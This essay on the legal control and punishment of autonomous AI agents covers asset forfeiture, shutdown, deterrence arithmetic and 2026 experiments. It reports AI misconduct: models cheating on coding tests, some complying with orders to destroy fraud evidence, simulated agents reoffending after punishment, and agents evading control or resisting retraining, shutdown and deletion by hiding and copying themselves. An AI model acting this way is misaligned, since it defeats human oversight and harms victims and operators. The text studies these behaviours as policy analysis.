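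American prosecutors can also use civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the asset itself. The government must show that the asset is connected to a crime and publish a notice inviting claims. If nobody files one, the court can award the asset to the government by default, and victims can then apply for a share. The procedure suits an agent's wallet rather well because it requires neither a human defendant nor legal personality for the agent.

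Civil forfeiture only changes who owns the money. In *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, prosecutors sought coins that a hacker had stolen from Silk Road, an online drug market. The coins were worth about $1 billion by 2020. The government got them because the hacker, called "Individual X" in the court papers, agreed to hand them over. If only the agent holds the key, the government could win ownership of $50 million in the same kind of case and still be unable to move it.

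The judgment would still have some effect. An exchange or hosting company that accepted those coins would be taking someone else's property, and a court could order it to return them. Suppliers could check for the coins on the public ledger, so the coins would become harder to spend, at least with businesses that care about the law.

Sealed hardware can also create a conflict between the police and the victims. If investigators find the one machine that holds the agent and its key, cutting the power stops the agent immediately, but it may also destroy the only key and make the $50 million impossible to recover. A judge would have to choose between ending the danger and preserving the victims' chance of repayment. If the agent is likely to steal again, stopping it is clearly the better choice, even though the people already robbed might never get their money back.

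The last resort is to rewrite the ledger. In 2016, after a thief took about $50 million in ETH from an investment fund called The DAO, most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the software that moved the money back. Those who objected kept the old ledger running as a separate currency. No court ordered this, and a court probably could not, since the operators of thousands of independent computers would have to comply. Those operators could have rejected blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions in the same way, but Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to do so.

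### Reducing an agent's activity and ending it

Punishing the people behind a running agent does not reduce what it does unless one of them still has a key, a shared wallet or a password. Punishment may still stop them from improving the agent or launching another, and it may deter others, which are good reasons to prosecute.

Bans on dealing with an agent reduce its activity, probably by a lot if exchanges and large companies obey, as they did with Tornado Cash. A ban or a freeze on its funds ends the agent only if it becomes insolvent and nobody rescues it. Both should stop an agent with little money in reserve, but not a rich one that holds its own keys. Cutting off an agent's model ends it if it can use no other, but an agent that can switch to an open-weight model will only become less capable.

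Removing every running copy ends an agent, provided that nobody restarts it. That was never possible with Tornado Cash, whose code is stored on every computer that keeps the Ethereum ledger. A language model is too large and needs too much computing power to run that way, so an AI agent has to run on particular machines that particular people own. In this respect it is easier to stop than Tornado Cash. The difficulty is finding the machines. Investigators would do well to start with the agent's payments, since an agent that pays for its computing on a public blockchain leaves a record of where the money went.

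## Would an AI agent respond to legal penalties?

A fine can compensate an AI agent's victims, but it improves the agent's conduct only if the agent's choices depend on what it stands to lose. Plans to fine agents through companies of their own assume that agents respond to potential losses, and several experiments in 2026 tested how much they do.

### Four reasons to punish

Lawyers usually give four reasons for punishing people. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, and deterrence discourages them and others from offending. Incapacitation makes offending impossible, for example by locking someone up, and rehabilitation reforms the offender.

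Retribution is the hardest to apply to an AI, because it is difficult to see how a program that may feel nothing could deserve to suffer. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap" that opens when a robot does serious harm. People look for someone to blame, but the robot is not a fitting target and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher warned that people might then pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) predicts that the public will want AI systems punished, including by courts. With most unstoppable agents, however, someone chose to release them, and that person is a better target for the public's anger. The gap arises mainly when nobody was seriously at fault, for example when a hobbyist dies and their agent keeps running.

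In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) argue that the law could coherently punish an AI, much as it punishes companies, for "Hard AI Crimes", where no identifiable person acted with criminal guilt. They argue that doing so would express condemnation and might deter. Their paper opens with a case in which the people behind the program were easy to find. An art project called Random Darknet Shopper gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market, and it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

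They still reject the idea, because it would require radical legal change, could hurt innocent people connected with the AI, and might lead to claims that AI deserves rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with broader civil liability. One suggestion is to designate a "responsible person" to answer for an AI's crimes. That would work for a company's agent, but a deployer who wants to stay hidden will not designate anyone.

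A developer who sees a court destroy one AI may decide not to build another like it. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *Hard AI Crime* that the AI itself can also be deterred. They accept that nobody can meaningfully blame it, but think it will count a penalty as a disadvantage when choosing what to do. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law would in effect set a design rule for deployers. Agents would have a mechanism for this kind of deterrence built in, and only people who leave it out or delegate carelessly would be punished.

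### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. For someone who cares only about the average financial result, breaking a rule does not pay if

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose an agent could make $10,000 by selling its customers' private data and has a 20 percent chance of being caught. A fine must exceed $50,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.2) to deter the agent. A $60,000 fine is enough, because the expected loss is $12,000, which is more than the $10,000 gain.

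An agent with only $30,000, including the money from the sale, can't lose more than that, just like a judgment-proof deployer. Its expected loss is at most $6,000, so the sale is profitable however large the fine. To deter the sale, the authorities would have to raise the chance of catching the agent above one in three.

Copies weaken the penalty further. If the agent divides its $30,000 equally among five copies that share its goal, and a court can reach only one of them, the group can lose only $6,000.

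| The agent's situation | Most it can lose | Expected loss at a 20% chance | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the whole $60,000 fine | $60,000 | $12,000 | More than 17% |
| Has $30,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | More than 33% |
| Has split $30,000 among five copies, one within reach | $6,000 | $1,200 | Impossible, since even certain punishment costs less than $10,000 |
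| Keeps all its money where only it can move it | $0 | $0 | Impossible |

Fines are most likely to deter an agent that keeps its money with an exchange or a bank, and least likely to deter the agents that most resist control. Large thefts are harder to deter than small ones. If an agent with $200,000 of its own stole $50 million, and a court could take both sums, the theft would still pay on average unless the chance of being caught was above 99.6 percent ($50 million ÷ $50.2 million).

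The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose shutdown would cost an agent $60,000 in future earnings. If a copy with the same goal can take over for $500, the loss falls to that amount. If the chance of shutdown is 20 percent, the expected loss is $100.

A promised reward can give an agent something to lose when a court cannot seize the funds in its wallet. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, in which trusted people would arrange benefits for an AI that performs as agreed. If the agent in the example stood to lose $60,000 of these benefits if caught, its expected loss would again be $12,000, enough to deter it. However, the agent would have to trust those people, because their promise would not be legally enforceable.

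### Whether an agent has anything to fear

Arbel and colleagues believe this calculation will work on capable agents. An agent that pursues a goal already adjusts when a tool fails or a method becomes expensive, and a fine is another expense. The agent need not be conscious or respect the law. They note that even *E. coli* bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins. For a penalty to work, it must hinder the agent's goal, and the agent must learn of it.

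The builders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed did not think agents would respond to penalties. One said that agents "lack a body to experience pain", and another that "they cannot be 'punished' or 'rewarded' like human players". Hu and colleagues add that agents cannot recall past mistakes or anticipate penalties. When an agent does store a record of a bad experience in its memory, the underlying model stays the same.

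Companies feel no pain and still respond to fines, so the absence of pain is a weak reason to think an AI agent would ignore penalties. A lack of memory is a better reason, but it mainly limits learning from one's own punishment. An agent that reads about a penalty can take it into account without ever having been punished. It is uncertain whether models do this.

### Small fines that reduced compliance

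In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier had no certificate and charged $2,800, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers varied the fine and how likely an audit sounded, and ran each combination 25 times.

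The smallest fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, so it could not outweigh the saving. The largest was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, and it outweighed the saving if the chance of paying was above one in three. When the rule was a firm command, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time with no fine mentioned, 34 percent of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100 to 48 percent when the researchers added the small fine.

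Deterrence theory predicts the difference in compliance between the small fine and the large one, but not the fall in compliance from no fine to a small one, because even a small fine makes breaking the rule more expensive. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found the same effect in 2000 at daycare centers, where more parents collected their children late after the centers introduced a fine. A small fine can lead people to treat breaking the rule as something they can pay for rather than something forbidden.

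Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed the command every time, with or without the small fine. The fine therefore cannot explain their obedience. The likely cause is training, although developers' descriptions of how they trained their models did not predict which ones would obey.

Other information in the prompt could matter more than the fine. When the prompt stated only that the regulation existed and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time. When it was told that another company had been fined, it complied 92 percent of the time. But when the company's board had ordered cost-cutting, five models, including Grok and Gemini, complied at most 4 percent of the time, regardless of the fine.

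The fine in this experiment fell on the employer. Some models weighed it even though they had nothing personal at stake, which supports Arbel and colleagues on one point. The result also suggests that the fine worked because it counted against the model's existing goal of saving money. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that telling models about an incentive without changing the task's payoffs did not shift their behavior in any of the four tasks where this was tried. A court that wants to deter an agent therefore needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

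Asking an AI agent whether a legal penalty would deter it may not show whether it would. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the outcomes models say they prefer and the outcomes that change how they work.

### Telling agents that an auditor will check

Ozer and Nti (2026) varied the chance of detection in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the runs, they told the model in a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files, but they did not threaten any penalty.

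| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The note clearly affected only GPT-5.6 and Kimi. Ozer and Nti registered their main analysis in advance, and it did not include Kimi or Gemini. In that analysis, the note's overall effect was too small to rule out chance after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. The model-by-model comparison came later and is more tentative, but the difference for Kimi is large. The Claude models never cheated in either condition, so their honesty cannot be a response to the auditor. Training is again the likely explanation.

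A clearer instruction prevented cheating better than surveillance did. Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification took priority and that they should leave the contradictory test failing and report it. None of the models cheated in any of the 280 runs. This is encouraging for a company that wants its agents to behave, but such an instruction is less useful against an agent whose deployer has given it different instructions and left no way to change them.

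### Punishing agents in a simulated town

Both of those experiments tested warnings, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, punished agents and recorded what they did next. Ten agents running on the same Grok model lived in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal and attack each other. Agents could report crimes, and if a report was proven, the offender lost points, which affected its pay. In one version, reports were proven at random, at rates taken from Australian crime statistics. In the other, a signed record of every action provided the proof.

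The signed record proved 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent without it, and crimes over five runs fell from 154 to 118. But the punished agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 punishments in both versions, typically within one simulated hour. Most of the other eight punishments came just before the run ended, when there was little time to reoffend.

A penalty cannot deter an agent if the penalty advances the agent's goal. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as something to avoid.

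The penalty was also too small. Intimidating another agent earned 80 points, and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report were proven, the expected loss was about 69 points (0.33 × 210), less than the 80 gained. Agents would have had to report more than 38 percent of crimes (80 ÷ 210) for the expected loss to exceed the gain. The experiment therefore does not show that agents ignore an adequate penalty.

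The other nine agents committed 28 crimes without the signed record and 11 with it. The drop may reflect deterrence, but the agents' prompts also told them that proof was certain, so either the proof itself or being told about it could have caused the drop. All the agents used one model, and two of the three researchers had designed the record system. The clearest result, which did not involve punishment, was that no crimes took place in any run when the system refused criminal actions.

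Punishment also failed to make AI agents more cooperative in a simpler game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players repeatedly chose how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When players could punish each other, human contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell slightly.

*Law in Silico* (2025), by contrast, reports that simulated crime rates fell as punishments seemed more severe. But the model, Qwen2.5-72B, was simulating people in different countries, so this may show only that it has learned how people are supposed to react.

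### Obeying the law without a penalty

Models also differ greatly when nobody mentions a penalty. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) had a fictional chief executive tell each model, ten times, to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 complied every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times and Grok-4 five times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. These are older models, but they all faced the same scenario, so the difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training.

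Instructions also affect whether agents obey the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents broke copyright law much less often when told to comply with it. When told to disregard legal limits, open-weight models chose far more copyrighted material, while proprietary models were less affected. This is a problem for controlling self-sovereign agents, which have good reason to use open-weight models because no company can withdraw them.

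### Retraining or deleting a model

If training explains more of an agent's conduct than penalties do, a court might do better to order retraining than to impose a fine. Retraining is the closest equivalent to rehabilitation. Abbott and Sarch list reprogramming among the possible sanctions, along with censure and deactivation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research in which an extra phase of training cut a measure of harmful behavior in one open model from 54 to 7 percent. Someone would still have to check that the agent had changed and was not just behaving well during tests.

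Deleting an agent is more reliable than trying to deter it, provided every copy is deleted, because deletion does not depend on the agent's goals. Regulators have already ordered companies to delete AI models, though for other reasons. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it built with users' photos. The order penalized the company's misuse of data rather than anything the models did, and Everalbum could comply because it held the models.

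With a self-sovereign agent, the answer depends on where its model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who could retrain it | Who could delete it |
|---|---|---|
| On the model company's own servers | The company | The company |
| On an ordinary rented server, from downloaded files | The hosting company, or the deployer if she kept access | The same people |
| In sealed hardware that accepts no outside changes | Nobody | Nobody directly, though the machine's owner can cut the power |

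In the first row, retraining would also change the model for every other customer, so closing the agent's account would usually make more sense. In the second, a hosting company could replace the model's files, but few such companies have the skill to retrain a model, and most would delete it. In the third, the developer of the original open-weight model could publish a better-behaved version, but nobody could install it in the agent.

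The threat of either sanction could also backfire. Arbel and colleagues explain that an agent may resist retraining for the same reason it resists shutdown, because an agent with new goals will not pursue its current ones. They note that Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because of safety risks from models that try to avoid shutdown. Fear of deletion gives an agent a reason to obey the law, but also a reason to hide and copy itself. Running a spare copy costs about a dollar an hour, which could easily be less than the agent would lose by giving up a profitable crime.
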